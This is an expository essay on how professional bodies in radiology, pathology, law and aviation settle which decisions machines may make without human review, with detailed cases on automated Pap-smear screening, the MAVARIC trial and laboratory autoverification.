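# How professional communities negotiate what AI may decide on their behalf: radiology, pathology, law and aviation

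## What a profession controls and how it can share a decision with a machine

By law or long custom, some decisions in radiology, pathology, law and aviation belong to a qualified member of the profession. A radiologist signs the report on a scan, a lawyer signs a court filing, and two pilots fly a large airliner. Machines can now do parts of this work, and members of these professions have argued with regulators, employers and manufacturers about which decisions a machine may make without a professional's approval. They usually argue through colleges, societies, bar associations and unions, all called "practitioner bodies" here, whether they govern a profession's members or only speak for them.

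Such an argument usually ends in a settlement, an arrangement in law or in practice that fixes who controls the task until somebody challenges it again. Sociologists studied settlements between human occupations long before software was involved, and two of their ideas, jurisdiction and boundary work, also apply to software with some adjustment.

### Jurisdiction and how professions share it

Jurisdiction is an occupation's recognised control over a kind of work, including who may do it and who judges it. The sociologist Andrew Abbott made the idea central to *The System of Professions* (1988). Earlier textbooks had mostly ranked occupations by whether they had a school, an association, an examination, a licence and a code of ethics. In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, Abbott (1998) rejected this view, which he likened to an escalator carrying every occupation up towards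 law and medicine. A licence does not protect an occupation once new knowledge changes its work or another occupation takes some of it away. Early in the twentieth century, for example, American psychiatrists moved out of the mental hospitals and took over outpatients from neurologists.

Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, divide jurisdiction into the authority to set a task's standards, to perform it and to judge the outcome. These can be separated, so a profession may let a machine perform a task while still setting the standards and judging the result. The work itself can also be divided. *Muscling in and Making Space* (2025) quotes Abbott's description of professional knowledge as what lets an occupation "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". On a chest scan, these steps might be noticing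 a pale spot, concluding that it is probably an old scar, and ordering no further tests, and a machine might do only the first.

*Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists three arenas in which occupations claim jurisdiction: the law, public opinion and the workplace. In the legal arena, lawyers and accountants fought in the US tax court over who could advise clients on the new income tax, a dispute that by Abbott's account ended in a draw in the 1920s. Abbott thought American professions use public opinion to build the power that later wins them legal protection. In the workplace, control goes to whoever does the job day to day.

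A profession's legal or public claim to a task may mean little in the workplace. Between 1937 and 1944, American lawyers reached national agreements with collection agencies, insurance adjusters, trust companies, estate agents and accountants about who could do what. Abbott (1986), in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, concluded from bar association records in New York and Pennsylvania that these agreements dealt largely with legal and public claims and had little to do with what happened in the workplace. Bankers and credit men ignored the state-level versions, and the lawyers had to keep negotiating. A rule about a machine deserves the same suspicion, because it sets what staff may do and someone still has to check whether they follow it.

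Full control is the best outcome for a profession. All fifty US states define the practice of law and of medicine in legislation and penalise people who practise without a licence (Prince and Davis, 2018, *Navigating Professional Norms in an Inter Professional Environment*). But "there are only so many full jurisdictions to go around", as Abbott writes, and most conflicts end in one of five more limited settlements. Kroezen and colleagues describe these settlements and apply most of them to the contested task of nurse prescribing.

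Under subordination, the older profession controls how all the work is divided, and another group works beneath it. Nursing is an example. *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix* (Schönfelder and Nilsen, 2016) repeats Abbott's account that nursing became subordinate after losing a power struggle with medicine. Under a division of labour, two groups do separate parts of one task on roughly equal terms. In supplementary prescribing, for example, a doctor assesses and diagnoses the patient, and a nurse then prescribes in consultation with the doctor but without direct supervision.

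Under intellectual jurisdiction, a profession keeps control of the knowledge and lets others do the work. Patient group directions come close to this. A team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes instructions for supplying a named medicine in a defined clinical situation, and a nurse may then supply it to eligible patients, strictly within those terms. Advisory control, the weakest form, is a right to interpret or soften what another profession does. A hospital chaplain has only this kind of control when helping a family make sense of a surgeon's recommendation. Occupations can also split a field by client. In Abbott's example from librarianship, small businesses get market data from the local library, while national retailers pay for private research.

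Professions can settle control of the same task differently in different places. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found seven countries that had introduced nurse prescribing. In some of these countries, nurses prescribe independently alongside doctors, an outcome that Abbott considered very rare. In others, they prescribe only under strict conditions and a physician's supervision. Nurses seemed to gain wider prescribing rights where the change was driven by a wish for efficiency, but this is tentative because there were so few countries.

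Abbott's competitors are occupations. A machine is not an occupation and cannot make a claim itself, so the claim comes from the company that sells it or from the hospital, court or airline that wants to use it. Abbott's 1998 article does allow for expertise held in things, as well as in people or organisations. Printed legal forms, for example, have let people do without lawyers for centuries. Abbott nonetheless judged things a smaller threat than organisations, because they took over only the most routine work, often stayed under the experts' own control, and could not change or reproduce themselves. *Evolving academic library specialities* (Cox and Corrall, 2013) reports a similar view from the 1988 book, that technology more often creates work for professions. Of Abbott's reasons, the claim that things cannot change themselves holds up least well now that software learns from the data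 it handles.

### Boundary work

Cox and Corrall also complain of a "survival of the fittest feel" in Abbott, who tended to treat talk of collaboration as disguised competition. Research on boundary work partly corrects this. Boundary work is what an occupation says and does to separate its own work from what others, or machines, may do. The idea comes from Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Philosophers had long looked for a criterion that separates science from everything else. Gieryn asked what scientists gain by drawing the line, and named three things: authority and careers for themselves, the denial of both to people they call pseudoscientists, and protection from political interference. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, he later examined disputes over phrenology, cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criterion for separating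 science from non-science.

A professional body that insists on human judgment for some task is doing boundary work, though its claim may also be true. Gieryn's theory explains the body's motive for making the claim, but only evidence about errors can show whether patients or passengers would be worse off if the body lost the argument.

*How professionals adapt to artificial intelligence*, by Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, is about AI in English accounting and law firms and uses three categories of boundary work from Langley and colleagues (2019). Competitive boundary work defends or extends a boundary, often with claims that members handle ambiguity better or that clients trust them more. Collaborative boundary work blurs or realigns it. Doctors specialising in genetics in Britain's National Health Service did both, guarding their work against other doctors while building partnerships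 with specialist nurses. In configurational boundary work, an outsider rearranges the boundaries between others, as hospital managers have done when putting clinical guidelines into practice. A regulator or employer deciding what a machine may do is in much the same position.

### The instruments, and who holds them

A practitioner body needs a way to put its arguments into effect. It may control one of the instruments below alone, share control of it, or only try to influence whoever controls it.

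| Instrument | What it can fix about a machine | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whether the law reserves the task for licensed people | Legislature, with courts interpreting |
| Licence | Which people may do or supervise the reserved work | State board, court or national regulator |
| Practice standard | How a competent member uses the machine and checks it | College, society or regulator |
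| Accreditation | What a school, laboratory or department must have in staff, training and equipment | Professional body, independent accreditor or state |
| Payment code | Whether anyone earns money from the machine's work, or from checking it | Insurer or government |
| Discipline | What happens to a member who relies on the machine carelessly | Licensing board, tribunal or court |
| Union contract | Staffing and duties at a particular employer | Union and employer together |

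Professions have traditionally sought control of the whole credentialing system, including state licences, association certificates and the accreditation of schools. *Professional Licensure, Organizational Behavior, and the Public Interest* links their autonomy to this system because it sets the standard of competence. Peers often handle discipline as well. In the United States, the licensing boards that try professionals consist of members of the same profession, and *Doctors Playing Lawyers* reports that these boards cover more workers than public and private unions combined.

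Professions usually do not control payment. Abbott noted in 1998 that insurers and governments set American doctors' fees, and that malpractice lawyers disciplined doctors more than the profession's own boards did. A union contract is narrower than any of these forms of control, but it is enforceable. *The NLRB's Deference and Abstention Policies* reports that, under general US labour law, collective agreements almost invariably send disputes to final and binding arbitration. (US airlines come under a separate statute, the Railway Labor Act.) The table leaves out authorisation of the machine itself, as a medical device or as part of an aircraft, because product regulators decide that and practitioner bodies can only lobby them.

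An organisation governs when its own decisions bind people; otherwise it has to lobby whoever can bind them. In Britain, the General Medical Council keeps the register that doctors must be on to practise. The Royal College of Radiologists examines trainees and publishes guidance, but cannot take a doctor off that register. The Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union, can bargain with an airline about crews, but the Federal Aviation Administration sets the US minimum crew.

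Some professional bodies claim more power than they have. The organised bar describes American lawyers as self-regulating, though formal authority over them lies largely with state supreme courts. Poppe (2025) reports that antitrust concerns now threaten to disrupt the roles of both the bar and the courts. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a case about dentists trying to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth, the US Supreme Court held that a state board run by active practitioners is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

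### Six ways to divide one decision

An imaginary patient with a cough has a chest scan. The scan shows a small early tumour, which the analysis software fails to mark.

When software is assistive, a qualified person must consider its output before making a decision. If the software misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist can still find it before writing the report.

With case sign-off, the software drafts the report, "no abnormality", and the radiologist approves it before it takes effect. The radiologist can stop the error at almost the same moment as before, but is now approving an existing reading and, in a hurry, may barely open the images. Approval can also come too late to catch what went wrong. Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals and found that AI tools had influenced which sources reached journalists, an omission that nobody could see in the finished story. Something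 similar would happen if software chose which of a scan's several hundred images the radiologist looked at.

Under monitoring with a power to intervene, the machine sends out reports without waiting for approval, while a radiologist watches and can halt or recall any report. The radiologist has until the patient's doctor acts on the result, perhaps a few hours, to stop an error. But the radiologist has to notice the error first, and a mistaken "normal" will not stand out among hundreds of others.

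In a rule-out arrangement, the software closes the cases it classes as clearly normal and passes all the others to a radiologist, who reads the uncertain scans and can correct false alarms. But if the software classes an abnormal scan as clearly normal, no radiologist reads it. The next chance to catch the error is an audit of closed cases, or a family doctor who wonders months later why the patient's cough has not gone.

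Under rule approval, a radiologist makes the human decision before the patient arrives, by approving the rules and limits the software follows, and does not review each case. A rule might, for example, let scans of non-smokers under 40 with a suspicion score below a set figure go out without a radiologist reading them. If a scan is wrongly cleared, the radiologist could have prevented the error by choosing a stricter limit. A later review of results may tighten the limit, but too late for that patient. The nearest human parallel is the patient group direction, which lets nurses give specified medicines under rules approved in advance. A large difference is that the nurse still assesses each patient in person.

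A system is autonomous when its output takes effect without a person reviewing that case. By this definition, the software is already autonomous for the scans it closes under rule-out and for every scan that goes out unread under rule approval. Under full autonomy, no person reviews any scan, including abnormal ones, and no practitioner sets the limits. The manufacturer and the product regulator could catch an error during testing. After that, it would be discovered only through the patient's illness or a pattern of similar failures.

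Computer scientists tend to use a coarser scale, with a human in the loop (roughly, approving), on the loop (watching) or off it (absent). In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) define decision autonomy as an AI system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. They examined AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps. A developer can set an AutoGen agent to consult a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Three raters scored ten applications built on the framework and gave seven of them the highest autonomy rating on this point.

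Even the strictest setting can be weaker than it looks, because a developer may add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue if nobody answers after a delay. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several tools. They suggest it may depend on which actions require approval. Requiring a radiologist to click "approve" does little if they have no time to look at the scan.

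Time is only part of the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have corrected it, and experiments have tried to measure how strong it is. Some invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose that the software misses 50 of every 1,000 tumours, and that a radiologist working alone misses one in ten. If their failures are independent, 5 tumours get past both. If the radiologist sees an unmarked screen, relaxes, and overlooks half of what the software missed, 25 do. Leaving aside correct marks that the radiologist wrongly dismisses, the share that escapes is

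P(software misses) × P(radiologist misses, given that the software missed),

and the second factor can be far worse than the radiologist's ordinary error rate. Bias is not the only reason, since a faint tumour is hard for software and radiologist alike. Double reading, in which two readers independently examine the same screening image, removes the influence of one reader's opinion on the other, but the faint tumour stays faint for both.

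## Cervical smears: machine clearance of slides from 1998

On 5 May 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a machine called AutoPap to clear up to a quarter of the cervical smears it processed without human review. A large British trial later measured how much disease this arrangement, known as rule-out, would miss. Radiologists now debate using rule-out for mammograms.

### Smear screening and the 100-slide cap

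For a smear test, a doctor or nurse takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide and stains them. A cytotechnologist, or cytoscreener in Britain, searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or might become so. The screener sends suspicious slides to a pathologist but usually reports normal slides, which are the majority, without a pathologist seeing them. Pathologists had therefore delegated most normal results to a subordinate occupation before laboratories began using machines to screen slides.

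Screening smears is repetitive, and a slide can hold tens of thousands of cells. In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that cut-rate "Pap mills" gave their screeners an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits the story with opening the way to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The rules that followed allow one person to examine no more than 100 slides in an eight-hour day, which leaves 4.8 minutes for each. The cap covers a person's combined work at all laboratories. According to Gagnon (2012), in a presentation to the federal advisory committee on laboratories, a supervisor sets each screener's own limit, which may be lower, and has to reassess it every six months.

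States can set their own limits. New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed revising the state's limit in August 2026, and the figures at issue were 80 and 100 slides.

### How AutoPap won permission to clear slides

NeoPath first sold its AutoPap machine for rescreening slides that staff had already examined, a use the FDA approved in September 1995. NeoPath then sought approval for AutoPap to screen slides before staff did. In September 1996 the FDA's advisory panel on pathology devices recommended against this and called for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary screening, as *In Brief* in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported. Citeline's *In Brief* reported that NeoPath returned with data from about 31,500 slides. On 28 January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended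 for Primary Screening*.

*Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, beudamed's copy of the FDA's database entry, lists the terms of the approval. AutoPap ranked slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells, and it could mark up to 25% of them as needing "no further review". People read the rest. The machine also had to select at least 15% of all slides for a second manual review. The approval excluded slides that a laboratory had designated "high risk", so staff still influenced which slides the machine could clear.

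Of 1,000 eligible slides, AutoPap could file 250 without human review. People would read the other 750 once and at least 150 of those again, for at least 900 readings in total. Ordinary practice at the time took about 1,100 readings, with 1,000 first readings and a random recheck of one slide in ten. AutoPap therefore saved at most 18% of human readings, less than the headline figure of 25%.

Wilbur, Prey and colleagues (1998), in *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology*, compared the two workflows on the same slides. Laboratories first processed each slide in the usual way, with a screener's reading and the random 10% recheck, then ran the slides through AutoPap. They archived roughly the lowest-ranked quarter as normal. Screeners read the rest knowing each slide's ranking score, and the highest-ranked slides got a second reading. Where the two workflows disagreed,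 a further review determined the true result. The AutoPap workflow found more of the abnormal slides, at both the mildest grade and the more serious ones, and raised fewer false alarms. *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, in Oncology News International, reported that the study behind the approval covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories.

Leaving a quarter of the slides unread was only one of the differences between the workflows. AutoPap also selected the most suspicious slides for a second reading, where ordinary practice chose them at random, and it showed screeners which slides were of concern. Those changes could have found enough extra disease to outweigh any missed in the slides archived unread. Comparing whole workflows was perhaps enough for a regulator, since women benefit if the whole workflow misses less, but it did not establish how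 safe the clearance was in itself. An abnormal slide that both workflows passed as normal would also have gone unnoticed, because slides were reviewed further only when the workflows disagreed.

After a merger and a sale, AutoPap became FocalPoint. In 2001 the FDA extended its approval to liquid-based slides, which laboratories prepare by suspending the cells in fluid to remove blood and mucus before putting the cells on glass. *MAVARIC*, the report of the British trial (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), describes the later version, which sorted the slides that people had to read into five ranks and set aside those with technical faults. A companion microscope then took the screener to ten marked places on a slide. If any showed abnormal cells, the screener read the whole slide.

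### Machines that kept a person on every slide

PAPNET, a rival system from the same period, was used to recheck slides that a person had already read, and it could not clear any. Laboratories sent the slides to a central station for scanning. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* explains that neural networks picked out suspicious areas, and the images came back on tape or CD-ROM for staff to view on a monitor. PAPNET could lead staff to reopen a negative result, but it only added to the human work on a slide. The FDA approved it in November 1995 and lists the approval as withdrawn in June 2009, by which time the system had left the US market.

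The ThinPrep Imaging System was a different compromise. Its manufacturer, Cytyc, described it as a device to assist in primary screening. It scans a slide and picks 22 small areas, called fields, which the microscope shows to the screener one after another. If all 22 look normal, the screener can report the slide as normal without examining the rest. If any looks abnormal, the screener reads the whole slide. The system does not rank slides, so it cannot file any of them unread. A screener therefore sees at least part of every slide, but on most slides only the machine has assessed the area outside the 22 fields.

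This raised an awkward question about the federal cap, which counts slides that a person examines. A slide that AutoPap clears uses up nobody's allowance. A slide that a person has seen in part is harder to count. The rules told laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions, and Faison (2012) notes that the ThinPrep imager formerly had an upper limit of 200 slides a day. In July 2010 the FDA issued an alert to clarify the counting, to the relief of many laboratories, by Paxton's account. As FDA (2016) sets out the method, a slide counts as half if the screener views only the selected fields, as one if the screener reads it all manually, and as one and a half if the screener does both:

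0.5 × (fields only) + 1 × (full reading only) + 1.5 × (both) ≤ 100.

If one slide in five needs a full reading after the screener has viewed the fields, the average slide counts as 0.7, and a screener can handle 142 in a day. A screener can reach the old figure of 200 only if no slide needs a full reading. A doubtful cell triples how much a slide counts toward the cap, which is reasonable because following up a suspicion takes time that a flat limit does not account for.

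Cytology's professional organisations argued about this pace. Roberson (2012), representing the American Society for Cytotechnology, told federal advisers that the 100-slide rule predated automated screening and much of the data entry that screeners now do. The society wanted a more accurate record of hours spent screening and enough flexibility to accommodate new technology. Recommendations in CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, went further, advising that a laboratory's average should not exceed 70 slides a day under the FDA's counting method. These arguments concerned how fast people should work beside a machine, not whether the machine may clear a slide. Practitioners could press for lower limits, but federal regulators, and manufacturers through their instructions, set the binding ones.

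### The Manchester trial

MAVARIC compared manual reading with automation-assisted reading in England's screening programme, which then relied on manual reading. Between March 2006 and February 2009 it collected samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester, of which Kitchener and colleagues analysed 72,837. The trial randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and 48,271 to both manual and assisted reading. The assisted readings used FocalPoint or the ThinPrep imager, depending on how the laboratory had prepared the slide. Manual screeners did not know which slides would also get an assisted reading. The worse of the two results determined the woman's follow-up, so a lesion that only one method detected was still followed up.

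The trial counted cases of CIN2+, which means cancer or precancerous change of at least the second of three grades, confirmed in a tissue sample. Treatment starts at this grade. In the group with both readings, 707 women had CIN2+. "Positive" below means the reading would have sent the woman for closer examination.

| | Assisted reading positive | Assisted reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual reading positive** | 577 | 83 |
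| **Manual reading negative** | 31 | 16 |

Assisted reading caught 608 cases (577 + 31) and manual reading caught 660 (577 + 83), giving a relative sensitivity of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). Kitchener and colleagues had planned to treat the methods as equivalent if the sensitivity of assisted reading was less than 5 percentage points lower. They estimated the gap at 6.3 points, assuming that manual reading has a sensitivity of 79%. They could not measure that sensitivity directly because women whose readings were all normal generally did not have their cervix examined afterwards.

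Screeners got through 60–80% more slides a day with the machines, but the cost per case found was almost the same. Over the lifetimes of 10,000 women, a model projected 72 cancers and 13 deaths with assisted reading, compared with 69 cancers and 12 deaths with manual reading. Those differences are small and depend on many assumptions about attendance and treatment.

The trial's review of the missed slides found that in about a quarter of them, the selected fields showed nothing abnormal, which suggests the machine failed to find the right place. In most of the others, the screener was shown the abnormal cells but passed them as normal. Some of these cells lay at the edge of a field, and the overlapping sweeps of a manual search would have brought them into view again. Several screeners found the assisted work more monotonous, which Kitchener and colleagues thought might have lowered their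 vigilance. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because the disagreements were spread evenly over three years.

Most earlier studies had favoured the machines, but many of them compared liquid-based slides read with a machine to conventional slides read without one, or did not confirm the results with tissue samples. A smaller trial by Roberts and colleagues used the same kind of slide for both methods. As in MAVARIC, sensitivity for high-grade disease was higher with manual reading (86.8%) than with the machine, in this case the ThinPrep imager (81.1%).

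FocalPoint did much better when it marked slides for no further review than when it guided a person's reading. These slides made up 22% of those it processed, and filing them unread would have missed 3.1% of the CIN2+ that the trial detected. Among routine screening samples, the share missed would have been below 1%. The trial could check this because a person had also read each of those slides manually. The 3.1% is not strictly comparable with the 8% shortfall in assisted reading, because the first is a share of all detected disease and the second is a difference between two methods. Kitchener and colleagues advised against automation-assisted reading but called no further review "very reliable" and said it could save staff time, even if laboratories kept some quick manual check.

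### How laboratories used the permission

There is little documentation of how many American laboratories filed slides unread. In several published evaluations, people continued to examine the slides. In a study by Bulgaresi and colleagues, summarised by Kitchener and colleagues, staff rapidly reviewed 24,503 slides that AutoPap had marked for no further review. They found 31 with possible lesions, about one in 800, though only about half of the women asked to repeat their smear did so. Passamonti and colleagues gave every slide a quick manual screen after the machine had ranked it. Evaluations in Wales and Derby used FocalPoint only for quality control, and a person also screened every slide. Researchers have their own reasons for checking every slide, so these evaluations are weak evidence about routine practice.

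Cost gave laboratories another reason to hold back. An Italian analysis found that AutoPap would match the cost of manual screening only in a laboratory that processed 60,000 samples a year and left 30% of them unread, a larger share than the FDA allowed. Fear of lawsuits, however, did not clearly favour manual reading, since CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* advised doctors that ordering the most accurate method available could help their defence in a malpractice case.

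### Digital slides and HPV tests

Newer software is more capable than AutoPap but is allowed to decide less. Hologic's Genius system photographs the whole slide, and a neural network picks out the cells that matter most and shows them in a gallery of five rows, each with six main images and six more in reserve. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* requires the user to review the entire gallery before interpreting any case, and to go back to the glass slide if the diagnosis is uncertain. The system cannot clear a slide without human review, as AutoPap could. Each gallery review counts as half a slide toward the daily limit, so a screener may do up to 200 a day.

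Hologic tested the system on 1,960 usable slides at four sites, where three teams each read their site's slides. For high-grade lesions or worse, sensitivity rose from 74.0% with manual reading to 81.5% with Genius, while specificity fell from 97.2% to 94.8%. Sensitivity rose from 54.4% to 83.8% at one site but fell from 87.4% to 77.5% at another. Much of the overall gain therefore came from a site where manual reading had been poor, and a laboratory with good screeners could detect fewer of these lesions after switching.

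Researchers have continued to study clearing slides that no person has read. *Robust whole slide image analysis for cervical cancer screening using deep learning* (2021) describes a system that could have excluded 49.3% of the negative slides in a test set of 1,170 without missing a positive one, about twice AutoPap's maximum share. But the cutoff depended on the lowest score of any positive slide in the test, which a laboratory cannot know in advance for new slides.

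Testing for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of nearly all cervical cancer, has changed the question of machine clearance more than any of this software. In April 2014 the FDA approved one such test, cobas, for first-line screening, on the evidence in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*. Where a programme tests for the virus first, the laboratory examines cells mainly from women who carry it. Kitchener and colleagues found that roughly 11–15% of women with normal slides carry HPV. At that rate, testing first would spare a laboratory from reading at least 85 of every 100 normal slides, far more than AutoPap could clear. The chemical assay clears these samples without anyone looking at the cells, much as laboratories release routine blood results under rules.

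The remaining slides come from women at higher risk, and the 1998 permission suits them poorly. It relied on a large supply of slides that were almost certainly normal, and it excluded from machine review any that a laboratory had labelled high risk.

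## Laboratory results and tissue diagnosis: what pathologists delegate and what they keep

Pathologists oversee both the laboratories that measure substances in blood and those that examine tissue from biopsies and operations. In many blood laboratories, software sends most routine results to the patient's doctor without anyone in the laboratory looking at them, a practice called autoverification. In tissue laboratories in the United States, a qualified person, normally a pathologist, signs every report. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits laboratories and sets conditions for autoverification in its checklists. It also lobbies Congress to keep physicians in charge of diagnosis.

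### One potassium result

Too much or too little potassium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm, and a badly handled sample can give a false reading. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) sets out the rules that a university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, applies to each potassium result. An imaginary patient's potassium was 4.0 mmol/L six weeks ago and is 4.4 today, in a laboratory whose reference interval, the range expected in healthy people, is 3.5 to 5.1.

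The software first checks that the analyser is working. The laboratory regularly runs control samples, and if their results have drifted, the software stops releasing potassium results. It also holds a result if the analyser has flagged a fault, such as a clot in the sample or residue from the previous one. The software then checks the quality of the sample. Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium and release it when they burst, so the analyser estimates how many have burst, and the software holds the potassium result if that estimate is above the manufacturer's limit.

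The value must lie within the range the analyser can measure and, for potassium, within the reference interval, so a result of 4.4 passes. A dangerously high or low result goes to a specialist in clinical biochemistry, who verifies it after the patient's doctor has been told.

The software then compares the result with the patient's last one, if there is one from the past 90 days. This is the delta check, and its limit comes from the formula

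limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²),

where CV_A is the percentage variation of the analyser and CV_W is the normal variation within one person. The √2 is there because both results vary, and 1.96 sets the limit so that chance alone would exceed it about one time in twenty. For potassium the limit is 14.4%, which implies a combined variation of about 5.2%. Today's result is 10% above the last one, so it passes. A result of 4.9 would also be normal, but it would be 22.5% higher, and the software would hold it.

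The last check uses other tests on the same sample. Potassium above 7 with low calcium suggests contamination with EDTA, an additive in some blood tubes that often contains potassium and binds calcium. Potassium above 6 with very low glucose and few burst cells suggests that the sample sat too long. The range rule would hold such high values anyway, so these alerts mainly help the specialist identify what probably went wrong. A smaller amount of EDTA could raise a dangerously low potassium to a normal-looking 4.0, and these rules could release that result if the patient had no recent one for comparison.

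A result that fails any check goes to the specialist, along with the name of the rule it broke. Today's result of 4.4 passes every check, so it is released without the specialist's review.

### Who approves and suspends the rules

The College of American Pathologists normally requires an authorised person to verify each result before the computer reports it. Its *Laboratory General Checklist* (2016) exempts autoverification from this requirement but imposes other conditions. The laboratory must define which results the software may release for each test. It must test the rules before first use, with samples chosen to challenge them, and again at least once a year and after any change that could affect them. Inspectors look for the laboratory director's approval of the initial tests.

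Software may not release a result unless recent control samples were acceptable, and it must hold any result with a flag it does not recognise. It must also apply the same delta checks that staff use when they release results by hand. Staff need a quick way to suspend autoverification if the test method, the analyser or the program goes wrong. *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update* (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021) describes a later requirement that laboratories keep an up-to-date record of the rules, detailed enough to use after a system failure.

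This is rule approval by the laboratory director. CAP requires limits but lets each laboratory choose them. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, whose guidelines the Çanakkale laboratory followed, advises laboratories to fit the rules to their own patients. The rule sets can be large. Zhongshan Hospital in China began with 359 rules for 60 tests, according to *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*.

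In Çanakkale, staff first tried the rules on simulated results at and around each limit, and on samples with added interfering substances. For about six months they then watched the software work on live results. A column beside each result showed whether the software would release it and, if not, why. Staff evaluated about 1.3 million results and found a fault in the potassium rule. The laboratory had set the rule's limits wider than the reference interval to allow for measurement error. Unstable voltage and changes in the water supply were shifting some results slightly, too little to fail the delta check, and the software kept approving them. Staff noticed this during manual review, and the laboratory narrowed the limits to the reference interval.

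They found the fault because they were still reviewing results that the software had passed. Once autoverification is fully running, staff would have to notice a similar fault through control samples or a doctor's complaint. Software can also watch for drift across many patients' results, but this system doesn't, which Çinpolat lists as a shortcoming.

### How much the software releases

In Çanakkale the software released 71% of individual results, but it released every result from only 21% of tubes, because even one suspicious result in a tube requires a specialist's review. Reference intervals usually cover 95% of healthy people, so if a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one falls outside its interval is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Release rates also varied widely by test. The software released 90% of sodium results but only 48% of glucose results, partly because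 the laboratory often did not know whether the patient had fasted.

Other laboratories report similar or higher rates. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports a rate of 77.8% after adjustments to the rules, and says the median time to a result fell from 122 to 89 minutes. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports that software released 79% of samples tested for blood clotting. In Çanakkale, less time was saved, with reductions of 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 for routine ones.

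A high release rate can result from good rules or lax ones. Telling which requires knowing how many of the released results a competent person would have held. Çinpolat could not calculate this because nobody had compared the software's decision with a specialist's for every sample. Specialists are also an uncertain standard. Çinpolat notes that agreement between the rules and seven independent reviewers ranged from minimal to moderate in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022).

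### CAP's case for a pathologist on every diagnosis

Tissue reports are subject to case sign-off. The federal rule, which FindLaw's *Standard* (2025) reproduces, requires a qualified individual to sign each one. If the signature is electronic, the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis must authorise it. CAP is therefore defending a control that the law already gives pathologists.

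CAP presented its position to two House subcommittees, in its *Statement for the Record* (2025) that September and another *Statement for the Record* (2026) the following February. Much of the wording is identical, and both say, "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses." According to CAP, a diagnosis combines the tissue with laboratory results, the patient's history and other clinical data, and this requires a licensed physician. AI can supply information, but it cannot diagnose or be responsible for decisions about care, so a physician must review and approve its output.

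CAP's practical argument is that manufacturers design these tools to flag anything that might matter, so a pathologist who simply accepted the flags would overdiagnose, and some patients would have treatment they did not need. This is a good reason to review flagged tissue, but it has less force for tissue the software classifies as benign, where the danger is a missed cancer. CAP also lists Pap smear screening among the uses in which AI is not meant to decide alone, although in 1998 the FDA let a machine file smears that no person had read.

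CAP asked Congress to avoid duplicating existing rules or infringing on the practice of medicine. It wants pathologists to lead the choice, set-up and monitoring of AI in their laboratories, because a tool's performance depends on local data. In 2025 it also asked for payment that recognises pathologists' responsibility for AI. Congress and Medicare control most of what CAP wants, but CAP can act on local testing itself. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that CAP's AI committee was drafting a guide for laboratories, which should test even tools the FDA has approved. For now the dispute affects a minority of laboratories, because most AI for tissue needs scanned slides and only about a quarter of practices told CAP they use them.

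CAP rules out in principle any tool that reaches diagnostic conclusions independently, but the Digital Pathology Association treats such a tool as something a laboratory could test. *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) offers frameworks for when AI may "replace or augment" existing approaches, and includes cancer diagnosis as an example. Replacing an approach need not mean replacing the pathologist, and Silberman told Allerton in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (2026) that pathologist oversight must remain central. Silberman also said that a tool that reaches diagnostic conclusions independently needs a different level of evidence from one that highlights areas of interest.

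The association also wants laboratories to test the scanner and the algorithm separately. An algorithm trained on one scanner's images can be less accurate on another's, and a single combined test might not show which of the two caused an error.

### What the FDA has cleared for slides

Paige Prostate was the first AI software the FDA authorised to find suspicious areas on prostate biopsies. The pathologist reads the slide, and the software marks the area most likely to contain cancer in case the pathologist has missed it. In the study behind the decision, 16 pathologists each assessed 527 slide images, 171 of them with cancer, once with and once without the software. According to the FDA, the software improved detection of cancer by 7.3% on average and did not affect the reading of benign slides. The study did not measure the effect on patients' final diagnoses, which usually depend on several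 biopsies. The FDA counted the pathologist's own evaluation among the safeguards against the software's errors.

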